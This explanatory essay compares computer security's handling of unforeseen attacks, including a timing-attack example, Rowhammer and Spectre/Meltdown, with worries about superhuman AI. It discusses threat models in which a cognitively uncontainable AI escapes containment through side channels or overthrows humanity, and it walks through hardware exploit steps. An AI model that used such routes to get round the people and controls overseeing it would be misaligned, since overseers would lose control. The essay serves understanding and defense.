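# What computer security's handling of unforeseen attacks can teach about unforeseen threats from superhuman AI

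## What it means to defend against an attack nobody has thought of

Computer security is the practice of making sure computers do only what their owners allow, even when other people try to make them do something else. Its practitioners have to protect systems against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in how they do this because a superhuman inventor, a hypothetical AI that devises new technologies far better and faster than all human researchers, could put a whole civilization in the same position.

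Engineers of every kind meet surprises. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (Mutlu, Olgun and Yaglikci, 2023), a talk about memory chips, opens with the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge and then the line "Security is about preventing unforeseen consequences". But unlike the wind that hits a bridge, an attacker deliberately looks for a program's weak point.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quantifies the difference between random errors and deliberate attacks. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the dialogue, and has long argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In his example, a program accepts one kilobyte of input, so it has 2^8,000 possible inputs (about 10^2,400), of which 10^100 make it misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs per second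 would take about 10^2,291 seconds on average to find a bad one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But someone who understands the program may be able to write a bad input directly. *Paranoia is a Virtue*, a guide for programmers, adds that people who stumble on a rare bug in an ordinary program avoid it afterwards, while some users of a security program look for rare bugs on purpose.

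### A login page and its flaw

Suppose a website's login program keeps the correct password in a file and compares each attempt with it letter by letter. The program stops at the first letter that does not match and replies that the password is wrong.

If a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with the right first letter takes very slightly longer to fail, because the program goes on to check the second. So an attacker can try passwords that start with a, b, c and so on, repeating each many times to average out network delays, then keep the letter that took longest and move on to the next position. A password of 20 lower-case letters has 26^20 possibilities, about 2 × 10^28, but this method needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 candidates, each tried many times.

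In computer security, the early stop is called a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, an essay that approaches AI through software security, defines a vulnerability as a mismatch between the programmer's intentions and the program's behavior. The script that sends the guesses and times the replies is an *exploit*. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the people who could fix it do not know about it.

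The flaw belongs to a *vulnerability class*, a set of flaws that share one underlying cause. Here the cause is that the time a computation takes depends on a secret. This is one kind of *side channel*, a physical or timing effect that reveals information the designers never meant to reveal. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky wrote for, describes how attackers once used timing to pick out valid login names on Unix machines, and how a timing attack worked against encrypted web servers in 2003.

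If the site's owner limits visitors to five attempts an hour, that is a *mitigation*, which makes the vulnerability harder to use but leaves its cause in place. To remove the cause, the programmer has to make every wrong password take the same time to reject.

CS 161's *Security Principles*, a university course text, describes a *threat model* as a model of who the attacker is and what resources they have. More fully, it is the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do and what the system must withstand. Whoever wrote the login page probably never wrote these down, but assumed an attacker would type guesses and read the replies, and didn't consider one who would also time them.

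How could the programmer have done better without thinking of the stopwatch? Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, recommends practice at seeing the world as an attacker would. In *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008), he suggests asking how one could evade any security device, or obey the letter of any law while getting around its spirit. Yudkowsky calls this ordinary paranoia and considers it the easier half of the skill. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the password file, so he hides the file, then encrypts it, and then has to hide the key.

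The harder half is to stop assuming that nobody can read the file. The site can store a *one-way hash* of the password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. It then hashes each login attempt and compares the results. An attacker who reads the file still does not have the password, even if he read it by a method nobody has invented yet. Hashing does not make the site safe, because the hash function may have a secret weakness, a user may choose "password", or an attacker may catch the password in memory as the user types it. But the programmer has removed one assumption from the argument for the site's security, which rules out every attack that depended on that assumption being false.

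### Three degrees of surprise

"Nobody thought of it" can describe very different situations. One way to sort them is to imagine giving the defenders a full description of the attack the day before it happens.

In the mildest case, defenders immediately recognize the attack as exploiting a new flaw of a known class, such as another website with the same early stop in its comparison. Most zero-days are of this first degree. Because textbooks already describe the cause of such a flaw, defenders can prepare for it without knowing where it is. They can search their code for every instance of the cause or write programs in a way that rules it out.

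In the second degree, the description startles defenders. The attack belongs to a class they have not yet described, but it works by known physics. They can test it in a laboratory, check each step against what they already understand, and find that it works. The standard examples are Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in the rows beside it, and Spectre, in which a technique that makes processors faster leaks secrets. Mutlu and Kim's *RowHammer* describes Rowhammer as perhaps the first circuit-level failure to become a practical and widespread security vulnerability. The border with the first degree depends on how one defines the classes. Spectre also leaks secrets through timing, as the password example did, but it counts as a new class because its cause lies in how the processor works and not in a careless comparison.

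In the third degree, defenders who read a description of the attack still see no attack, because it relies on facts about the world that they don't have. Computer security offers no clear example, since human attackers and defenders draw on much the same science, but the worry about superintelligence is largely about this degree. A milder version of that worry also appears outside Yudkowsky's circle. Forethought's research paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated" after bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology, without settling whether we would understand them if we saw the plans.

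### Uncontainable agents and rich domains

The AI literature has a name for the third degree. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and cannot do. An agent can be uncontainable in one domain and containable in another. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might play, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the table.

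Superior intelligence is the classic reason people fail to predict what a system will do. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play chess at least as well by making those moves. But a program that is less capable than a person overall may also surprise people if it searches possibilities that people search badly. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. In one old example, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a clock circuit arranged its transistors into a radio.

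The third degree is strong cognitive uncontainability, in which the agent knows facts we lack and its winning strategies rely on them, so we would not recognize those strategies in advance as winning. Nothing described so far reaches this degree, since someone who loses to Deep Blue can recognize the checkmate and can usually work out afterwards where the game went wrong. Yudkowsky illustrates strong uncontainability with someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a proposal to run cold river water over the surfaces of the house, but a sketch of an air conditioner would make no sense to him, because he does not know the facts about pressure, evaporation and heat that make it work.

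In the illustration, nobody explains the machine or switches it on. If somebody switched it on, the man would feel the cold air and know that something had cooled his house. So the claim is about what a defender can foresee, and it leaves open how much a defender could notice once the unrecognizable thing has begun to act.

Whether an agent can surprise us this way depends also on where it acts. Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that two conditions hold:

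1. The space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for us to search it for all the best ones.
2. The known workings of the domain do not let us easily set absolute bounds on what can happen or on which goals someone could reach.

Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. A person can learn perfect play, and then even a superintelligence can do no better than draw. Chess as pure logic meets the first condition but largely fails the second, because the rules guarantee, for instance, that White will never have three kings.

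The guarantees no longer hold when the same game is played in a real room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists what becomes possible: annoying the opponent, drugging him, bribing the referee, switching the pieces while he looks away, or sabotaging the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. On this view, a real game of tic-tac-toe is a richer domain than the abstract game of go, because things in the real world are entangled with so many other things. The article also acknowledges that entanglement alone does not give control. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but nobody expects even a superintelligence to steer the Moon with pebbles. The argument for "almost all" rests on examples, not a proof, so its strength depends on how often an apparent exception turns out to allow moves nobody had considered.

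Such holes have turned up in computers. *AI safety mindset* describes a fictional builder who protects a program that asks for a password. He proves mathematically that the program can only answer "Yep" or "Nope" and will not act without the right password. He inspects every transistor under a microscope. He puts the machine in a fortress with its own generator, behind a door that needs twelve keys, with only a network cable leading out. A cryptographer then gets the password through the cable by timing how long each "Nope" takes, as on the login page.

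The proof was correct, but it bounded only the set of messages the program could send, not the time it took to send them. A program is an abstract object with inputs and outputs, but the computer that runs it also takes time, draws power, gets warm and gives off radio waves. The Arbital page mentions that patterns of memory access can transmit on mobile-phone frequencies, and adds that even a shielded cage may leave open some other channel that nobody thought of. A proof about the program can make the program a narrow domain in Yudkowsky's sense, but the machine running it is still a rich domain.

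On a less gloomy note, the cryptographer in the same story points out that the trick does not work against a professional's system, because professionals make sure that timing, power use and other side channels do not depend on secrets. They learned to do so after somebody discovered this class of attack.

### Two opposite lessons

People who carry this experience over to superhuman AI arrive at contrary conclusions.

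One view is that unforeseen attacks always come, so the cleverer attacker wins. *AI safety mindset* compares a bridge builder, who needs one design that stands up, with a security engineer, who needs one design that withstands *every* attack the opponent can think of. A more intelligent opponent can think of more attacks, and the failure of past attacks is only probabilistic evidence that the rest will fail. *AI safety mindset* grants that enormous effort can make files so hard for human spies to read that a government has to send a burglar. But if the gap in intelligence is more like that between a mouse and a human, it holds that we may be unable to achieve security at all, and would struggle to know if we had. Its answer to anyone who wants an unhackable operating system with the world at stake is "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Yudkowsky therefore insists that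 the first line of defense be an AI that does not want to hurt us.

AI that falls short of superintelligence has already prompted similar pessimism. In 2026, Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research center, argued that the doctrine of staying ahead of attackers through superior skill "has a ceiling". The argument followed a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser.

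Critics have questioned two parts of Yudkowsky's version. A reader commented on the Arbital page that it is sensible to assume a powerful optimizer may optimize very well, but considerably more speculative to assume that training an impressive system may produce a malicious superintelligence. The second criticism concerns the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. One question the book leaves open, according to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

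The opposite reading is that systems routinely survive unforeseen attacks, so preparation works. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that the internet brought new classes of attack, such as worms that spread from machine to machine and did billions of dollars of damage. Society responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating testing and getting better at distributing fixes, rather than by restricting computers. Tools that find vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a while, when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping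 sites and search engines.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the general case for centering policy on resilience, which means acting now to improve our ability to deal with unexpected developments. It would put the main defenses against a misaligned AI outside the model, in hardened infrastructure and layered controls, as with defenses against criminals. It also concedes that its worldview conflicts with one focused on superintelligence. Spreading AI widely builds resilience against human misuse, but it risks letting a superintelligence loose if such a thing is possible.

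*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a bolder version of the optimistic lesson. It argues that new exploits, including Spectre, turn out to be minor and very hard to profit from, and that heavily studied software probably has few undiscovered bugs left. The Mythos disclosure is evidence against the second claim but not the first, because finding a flaw is a separate task from profiting from it.

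The dispute is also only partly about the third degree. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog essay, argues that AIs of roughly human ability might win by sheer numbers, using only methods we would recognize. Schneier makes a similar point about hacking in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). An AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and only sophistication has much to do with surprise. He leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

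Optimists and pessimists both draw on a history in which the attackers were people and the surprises were of the first or second degree. For the optimists to be right, whatever limited the damage from those surprises must also work against an opponent that is not a person, while the pessimists are right only if the gap in intelligence is large enough to defeat preparation that did not depend on foreseeing the attack.

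## Rowhammer: how a memory fault became an attack

Rowhammer is a memory fault that lets a program change data it has no permission to touch, just by repeatedly accessing its own data. It is a standard example of a second-degree surprise. Researchers published it in 2014, so the case also shows what defenders have managed to do with twelve years' notice.

### How a memory chip holds a bit and loses it

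The main memory of almost every computer is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell, which consists of a tiny capacitor that holds electric charge and a transistor that acts as a switch. The cells form rows, and one wire works all the switches in a row. When a program needs data from a row, the memory controller, a circuit that sends commands to the chip, puts a voltage on the wire. This opens the row and copies its contents into a buffer. The controller must close the row before it can open another in the same part of the chip.

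Capacitors leak, so the controller also has to recharge every row at regular intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds. Engineers call this refreshing.

Repeatedly opening and closing one row makes some cells in the rows beside it leak charge much faster than usual. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell's charge changes enough to flip its bit. Mutlu and Kim trace the problem to the drive for denser memory. Smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together, so they are easier to disturb.

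For most of the past twelve years, defenders were repairing a fault whose physics nobody could fully explain. In 2014 the discoverers could not analyze the chips' insides, so they offered three possible explanations, and at least two major manufacturers confirmed that all three could contribute. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes one mechanism in more detail. While a row is open, defects near its wire trap electrons. When the row closes, the electrons escape and some drift into a neighboring cell. On the other side of a cell, the wire can instead pull electrons out, which flips bits in the opposite direction. Earlier models of hammering a row from both sides predicted flips only from 1 to 0, but real chips flip both ways.

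### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

A random bit flip might crash a program or spoil a photograph. Rowhammer's flips are also a security problem because they can get around the protections that keep programs apart. The operating system gives each program its own areas of memory and refuses requests for anything else. Mutlu and Kim name two rules that memory must follow for this to work: reading must not change data anywhere, and writing must change data only at the address written to. Rowhammer breaks both. The attacking program requests only addresses it is allowed to use, so the operating system allows the requests, but the flips occur in rows that may not belong to it.

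A cell that flipped once will also probably flip again under the same pattern of memory accesses, so an attacker can design an exploit that relies on that flip.

One valuable target is the *page table*, in which the operating system records which blocks of physical memory a program may use. Suppose an entry assigns a program block 5, or 0101 in binary. If the third digit flips, the entry reads 0111, and the program can now use block 7. In 2015, Project Zero, a security research team at Google, used such a flip to give a program access to its own page table. By editing the table, the program could then access all of physical memory.

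Other researchers flipped bits in a cryptographic key belonging to another customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others), which made the key much easier to break. Hashing the passwords on a login page wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the memory, because they can alter the program that checks the hashes. The programmer who hashed the passwords no longer assumed that the password file was secret, but still assumed that memory keeps what the processor puts there.

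### What people knew before 2014

Some engineers had reason to expect Rowhammer. They already knew that reading flash memory, the kind in USB sticks, can disturb data stored nearby. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) recalls that his group was studying this problem in flash and wanted to know how common it was in DRAM. The memory industry was aware of the DRAM version by 2012, and several early patent applications proposed circuits to count how often each row opens. But there was still no thorough set of experiments or demonstration on a real computer.

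Mutlu's group submitted a paper to a conference in May 2013, which rejected it. The group tested more chips, improved the proposed remedies and got the paper into another conference in 2014, although two of the six reviewers still voted against it.

The published study tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that plug into a computer, from three major manufacturers, and bits flipped in 110 of them. The earliest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues caution in *FLIPPYRAM* (2026) that the study used special equipment to control the modules directly, so ordinary software may have been able to attack fewer of them. But the original researchers also wrote an ordinary program, with no special privileges, that flipped bits on three systems with AMD and Intel processors. They suggested that someone could develop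 it into an attack with some engineering effort, and Project Zero did so the next year.

Before anyone published the attack, memory engineers knew about the fault, and anyone who understood page tables could have worked out what a flipped bit in one would do. A memory company with a few people who thought like Schneier could probably have foreseen the attack by 2012. That reading is more hopeful than "nobody could have known", though a little embarrassing for the industry.

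### Faster refresh for chips already sold

The 2014 paper examined seven remedies, from building better chips to retiring weak cells. Most of them were useless to people who already owned a computer, because they required hardware changes that can't be sent over the internet like a software patch.

In machines already sold, computer makers could change only how often the controller refreshed the memory. Almost all of them raised the rate, and Apple credited the paper when it did so. Mutlu's group had thought this fix sacrificed too much speed and energy, but he describes it as the only practical one for machines already in use.

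Refreshing memory more often gives only limited protection. If opening and closing a row takes about 48 nanoseconds, an attacker can do it about 1.3 million times in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes. Doubling the refresh rate cuts this to about 670,000. Mutlu gives 10,000 openings as an example of how many are enough to flip a bit in recent chips. To stop an attacker from reaching that number, the controller would have to refresh each row every 0.48 milliseconds, or 133 times as often as before, which would leave the computer little time for anything else.

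### Tracking sold as a cure

Makers of new hardware had more options. The paper's preferred method was PARA, in which the controller refreshes a row's neighbors with some small probability each time the row closes. The controller does not need to recognize an attack or remember which rows a program has used, because opening a row often enough will eventually trigger a refresh of the rows beside it.

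Suppose the controller refreshes a given neighbor with probability *p* = 0.001 each time it opens the row. The chance that the neighbor goes without a refresh through *N* openings is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If a flip takes 100,000 openings, the chance is below 10^−43. If it takes only 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and an attacker who keeps trying would succeed within seconds. Raising *p* to 0.005 lowers the chance to about 2 × 10^−22. So the method still works on weaker chips if somebody raises *p*, though this requires more refreshing. In the original tests the slowdown was under 0.75%.

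Intel built a related method into some of its memory controllers. The chip makers put a tracker inside the memory itself, starting with the DDR4 generation. The tracker samples which rows open most often and refreshes their neighbors, a technique called *target row refresh* (TRR). The makers advertised the new chips as free of Rowhammer.

In 2020, an attack called TRRespass refuted this claim. The tracker could record only a few rows, so researchers hammered more rows than it could record, and it missed some of them. As *FLIPPYRAM* recounts, this worked on 13 of 42 modules. A later tool, Blacksmith, searched automatically for access patterns that a tracker would miss, and flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules its developers tested.

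Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), who survey 48 proposed defenses in *SoK*, attribute the failure partly to cost, since the makers had given tracking as little chip area as possible. The makers also kept the designs secret, so outsiders had to reverse-engineer a tracker before they could find out whether it worked. PARA's protection follows from a calculation that covers every order in which an attacker might open the rows, whereas the trackers had passed tests against the patterns their designers had thought of.

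Many people trusted a different defense, *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra check bits so that the memory can repair small errors. Security Boulevard's *Rowhammer Redux* (2021) relays a press report that cloud services remained largely safe because their more expensive memory included ECC. But researchers had already published an attack on ECC server memory in 2019. The press report also judged that Rowhammer was not yet much of a real-world threat, but that incremental advances could one day change that.

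### A second way to disturb a row

*RowPress* (Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues, 2023) described a related fault, in which holding a row open for a long time also disturbs its neighbors. The researchers tested 164 DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers. When a row stayed open for 7.8 microseconds, a flip took on average about 18 times fewer openings than with ordinary hammering. In the extreme case of 30 milliseconds, a single opening was enough.

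A defense that counts row openings can miss this. On a computer with Rowhammer protection, an ordinary program used RowPress to flip bits where conventional hammering failed. Fewer than 0.013% of the cells that flipped under RowPress also flipped under Rowhammer. The researchers adapted existing defenses by limiting how long a row stays open and lowering the number of openings allowed. These changes slowed a version of PARA by a further 3.6% on average.

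Some of the industry had known about this effect, too. *RowPress* mentions in a footnote two earlier patents by the memory maker Micron that describe it under another name.

Whether RowPress is a new class or a new example of the old one depends on how the old class is defined. Defenders had known for nine years that accessing one row disturbs another, and RowPress fits that description. It falls outside the narrower class of "opening a row too many times", and engineers who defined the problem that way built defenses that counted the wrong thing. However, a description broad enough to include RowPress would have told them less about what to build.

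### DDR5 and graphics cards

The next generation of memory, DDR5, did better at first. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that its trackers had considerably fewer blind spots than those in DDR4, but still had some. The Phoenix attack worked on all 15 modules tested, which came from SK Hynix, one of the three major manufacturers. It took full control of a computer in under two minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. Google, a partner in the work, calls it the first such takeover on a standard desktop system with DDR5 in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*.

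The result is narrower than the headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers tested only one processor platform, AMD's Zen 4. The entry in the GCVE vulnerability database (2025) covers modules that SK Hynix made from 2021 to 2024. For these modules, the emergency remedy was again to refresh the memory more often. *Phoenix Rowhammer Attack Defeats DDR5 Protections Enabling Rapid Privilege Escalation*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, says that tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack in tests and reduced performance by about 8.4%.

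Graphics cards use a different type of memory, and researchers first flipped bits in it in 2025. That early attack was weak, but it could make a machine-learning model on the card less accurate. In April 2026, two teams used bit flips on a graphics card to take over the whole computer. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, relays a report that both attacks worked only with the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, turned off. The unit is often off by default, and a third attack, announced a day later, worked even with it on.

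NVIDIA recommended turning on the error-correcting code (ECC) on its cards. This was reasonable at the time, because the published attacks had produced between 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte on the card they were all tested on, few enough that two flips would rarely fall in the same small block of data. The code can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. But three wrong bits can look the same as a different single error, and the code can then "repair" the block to the wrong data without raising an alarm.

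Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that flips could not be assumed to be rare. With ECC off, they measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, close to the 550,000 that Blacksmith had reached on ordinary DDR4. The flips left two wrong bits in 387 blocks and three wrong bits in two blocks.

They then turned ECC on for only one card, the A6000, because the other three were rented from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. On the A6000 they caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one stopped the card until someone reset it. A dishonest customer could use this method to damage a card's error record within 18 hours and ask for a free replacement. They also took control of the host computer in two ways. One exploited a silent miscorrection. The other used the roughly 10 milliseconds between the detection of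 a double error and the shutdown of the program, but worked only with the IOMMU off.

GPUThor did not flip bits on the other kinds of card the team tried, including some newer models and those with stacked memory (HBM), so the attack shows only that ECC is inadequate on one family of cards. Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and the company asked them to keep quiet until 25 August, when it planned to release a security notice, which can warn owners but can't strengthen the ECC on their cards.

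### Fewer accesses, and the case for counting them all

Kim and colleagues report that the number of row openings needed to flip a bit has fallen by more than a factor of 40 since 2014. They add that the overhead of defenses often grows faster than this number falls, and that normal programs can now cause flips by accident in special circumstances. The decline may not be uniform. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, measured two DDR5 devices and found them about as vulnerable as DDR4, although many people had expected them to be more vulnerable.

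The remedy researchers now recommend most is *per-row activation counting* (PRAC), which gives every row its own counter, so an attacker cannot overwhelm it with extra rows. JEDEC, which writes memory standards, has added PRAC to its specification, and Lin and colleagues list it among the defenses that could stop GPUThor.

But a standard does not by itself put counters into the computers people own. Jattke tested three Intel and AMD processors and found that none used a related optional feature of DDR5, in which the controller gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes. Older modules have no per-row counters to turn on.

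Counting also needs a limit, which is hard to set. *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) tested 212 DDR4 chips and measured nearly 318,000 rows a thousand times each. The lowest number of openings that caused a flip varied over time by at least 21%. The weakest row in one measurement could rank 213th in another. Manufacturers don't publish these limits, so system designers have to estimate them by testing.

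The researchers propose accepting that some bit flips will occur despite the defense. In their model, a defense set by a single measurement and backed by a simple error-correcting code suffers an uncorrectable error about every 14,000 hours (19 months) in the worst case. If the system also checks its memory about every 65 hours and gives stronger protection to any row where a bit has flipped, the interval rises to about 18 million hours (2,100 years). The estimate depends on a model of chips tested so far, and it would need revision if someone discovered another effect like RowPress.

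### Does anyone actually use it?

Some hardware and software engineers think the concern about Rowhammer is overblown. They argue that it works in papers because the researchers set up the conditions. The target has to run the attacker's code, the attacker has to know the exact hardware, and the attack needs time to work. As of 2022, after eight years and dozens of papers, nobody had publicly identified a real attack that used it. These engineers also resent people citing Rowhammer in arguments about AI as if it proved that security is hopeless.

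The attacker does need to run code on the target, but many targets allow it. A browser runs code from every website its user visits, and researchers have hammered memory from JavaScript, the language of web pages. They have also done it from a phone app with no special permissions and from one cloud customer's virtual machine to another's. One attack worked over a network connection that gave remote machines direct access to memory. The objection is much stronger for a satellite or an industrial controller that runs only its owner's fixed program and accepts very little input. Its designers can avoid most of the problem by never letting outsiders run code on it.

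Memory controllers scatter data across a chip in undocumented ways, and working out which addresses are physical neighbors turned out to be a serious obstacle for attackers. *FLIPPYRAM* automated the whole process and distributed thousands of USB sticks so volunteers could test their own computers. Volunteers sent back 1,006 sets of results from 822 machines. The tools worked out the layout in 45% of cases and flipped bits in 12.5%.

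This is well below the 31% to 100% that several laboratory studies had reported for DDR4. Volunteers who collect Rowhammer sticks at conferences are not typical computer owners, and every tool that worked on DDR4 relied on a memory setting that an ordinary program usually cannot enable, so the share a real attacker could exploit might be smaller still. Heckel and colleagues nevertheless consider 12.5% enough to interest criminals, and think the share could rise to between 20% and 40% as people write more reliable tools, which are now in short supply.

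Secrecy about chip layouts slows attackers down, but it also slows defenders. Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar (2022) argue in *The Price of Secrecy* that it makes defenses in the memory controller less efficient and leaves vulnerabilities in them, because designers don't know which rows need protection. An attacker has to work out the layout only for the machines he wants to break into, while a controller's designer has to work it out for every chip a customer might plug in.

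The 2025 and 2026 attacks differ in how much time they need. Phoenix took less than two minutes on a desktop computer. GPUThor's takeover with ECC on also took less than two minutes, but it first needed about four days of preparation on the same card. Four days is a long time to hammer a rented machine unnoticed, though perhaps not a workstation that nobody monitors.

The strongest part of the objection is the absence of real attacks. Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, reviewed 32 papers on offensive uses and knew of no attack outside academia. They criticized the field for small samples, unrealistic scenarios and generous assumptions about what an attacker can do. In September 2025, the GCVE entry for Phoenix listed its exploitation only as "poc", or proof of concept. Someone may have used Rowhammer without leaving a recognizable trace, since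 the bit flips don't look like writes to software. But eleven years is a long time for a useful criminal technique to stay secret. More likely, people who can already run code on a machine usually have an easier way to take it over.

This partly supports the LessWrong essay's claim that new exploits are hard to profit from, but it does not show that defenders solved the problem.

### Knowing the attack without being able to close it

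Had defenders learned of Rowhammer a day before the first attack, they could have done almost nothing about the chips already in use. After twelve years, they can explain it, reproduce it and calculate how often a given defense will fail, but attacks still succeed on recent hardware. Foreseeing an attack therefore helps less than one might expect if defenders cannot change what it exploits.

Rowhammer is hard to eliminate partly because its cause is also what makes memory cheap. Jattke thinks nobody is likely to eradicate it without fundamentally changing DRAM. He contrasts it with attacks such as Spectre, which manufacturers can address by updating the processor's internal code or in the next processor. Buyers want more memory for less money, and few ask how many times they can open a row before bits in a neighboring row flip.

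Rowhammer has done little known damage, mostly because it is troublesome to use. An attacker has to get code onto the machine, map memory that the manufacturer won't document, and perhaps wait several days for the right bit flip. The machine's owner can prevent the first step. The other two take skilled work and patience, so they protect people only as long as attackers are short of both.

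## Spectre and Meltdown: how a processor speed-up leaked secrets

Unlike Rowhammer, which lets a program change forbidden data, Spectre and Meltdown let a program read it. Researchers published the two attacks in January 2018. Both exploit side effects of the way processors save time, so they work even on computers whose software has no bugs.

### How a processor works ahead

Reading from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, and a processor could do a lot of work in that time. So processors keep copies of recently used data in *caches*, small memories on the chip that respond much faster. Data enters a cache in blocks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. If a program reads an address and the data arrives quickly, the data was probably already in the cache. A program with a precise clock can therefore find out what the processor has recently read.

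A cache doesn't help with data that isn't in it yet. Suppose a program reaches an "if" whose answer depends on a number still on its way from memory. The processor uses a record of how similar branches went before to guess which way this one will go (*branch prediction*). It then saves a checkpoint of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues along the predicted path (*speculative execution*). A correct guess saves hundreds of cycles. After a wrong guess, the processor restores the checkpoint and takes the other path, having lost little more than the time it would have spent waiting.

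When a processor guesses wrong, it undoes only the effects that programs are supposed to see. Whatever it read in the meantime stays in the cache. Engineers had assumed that wrong guesses had no effect on security because the processor undid them.

### Stealing a byte with a wrong guess

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, explain the basic attack with two lines of ordinary code:

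```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Here `array1` is a list, which had 16 entries in their demonstration, and `x` is a number that an outsider supplies. The first line is a *bounds check*, which makes sure that `x` points inside the list. The second line looks up entry `x` and uses the result to choose a position in a larger table, `array2`. The attack goes as follows:

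1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of `x`, so the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker pushes `array1_size` and `array2` out of the cache, for instance by reading a lot of other data. He then supplies an `x` far beyond the end of the list, which he has calculated so that `array1[x]` falls on a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory. Say the byte is 83, which stands for the letter S.
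3. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it predicts that the check will pass. It reads 83, multiplies it by 256 and reads position 21,248 of `array2`, which brings that part of the table into the cache.
4. The value of `array1_size` arrives, and `x` turns out to be too large. The processor discards its results and restores its registers, and the program continues as if it had never read the secret.
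5. The attacker reads positions 0, 256, 512 and so on in `array2` and times each one. Position 21,248 responds quickly and the others slowly. Dividing by 256 gives 83.

Multiplying by 256 puts each possible value of the byte on a separate cache line. To get the next byte, the attacker adds one to `x` and repeats the process. The demonstration program read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet, so it could copy a megabyte in under two minutes.

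The victim's code contains no mistake, and it includes the bounds check. Earlier timing attacks, like the one on the login page, could reveal only data that a program was using, so programmers could respond by hardening the few programs that handled keys and passwords. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, note that Spectre also exposes data that is just sitting in memory. These engineers worked on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

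Kocher and colleagues also wrote a JavaScript version of the attack that read private memory from the browser process running it. Chrome had made its clock less accurate to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers started a second thread that counted down continuously and used its counter to measure time.

Another version of Spectre exploits jumps whose destination the program looks up while it runs. The processor predicts these destinations too, and on the chips tested it identified jumps by only part of their addresses. An attacker's program could therefore use its own jumps to train the predictor to mispredict another program's. The victim would then speculatively run a fragment of its own code that the attacker had picked because it leaked data. In a test on Windows, the researchers found a suitable fragment in a library that Windows programs share.

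### Meltdown and the late permission check

Meltdown needs no suitable code in the victim. It targets the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which has access to all the machine's memory. Before 2018, the major operating systems included the kernel's memory in the address map of every running program, because this made switching between program and kernel faster. A permission setting instructed the processor to refuse if the program tried to read the kernel's memory.

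The affected Intel chips did block the forbidden read, but slightly too late. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes a race between fetching the data and checking the permission. Before the block took effect, the next few instructions could use the forbidden value to choose an address and read from it. The processor then discarded everything those instructions had done except their trace in the cache, which the attacker detected by timing, as in Spectre.

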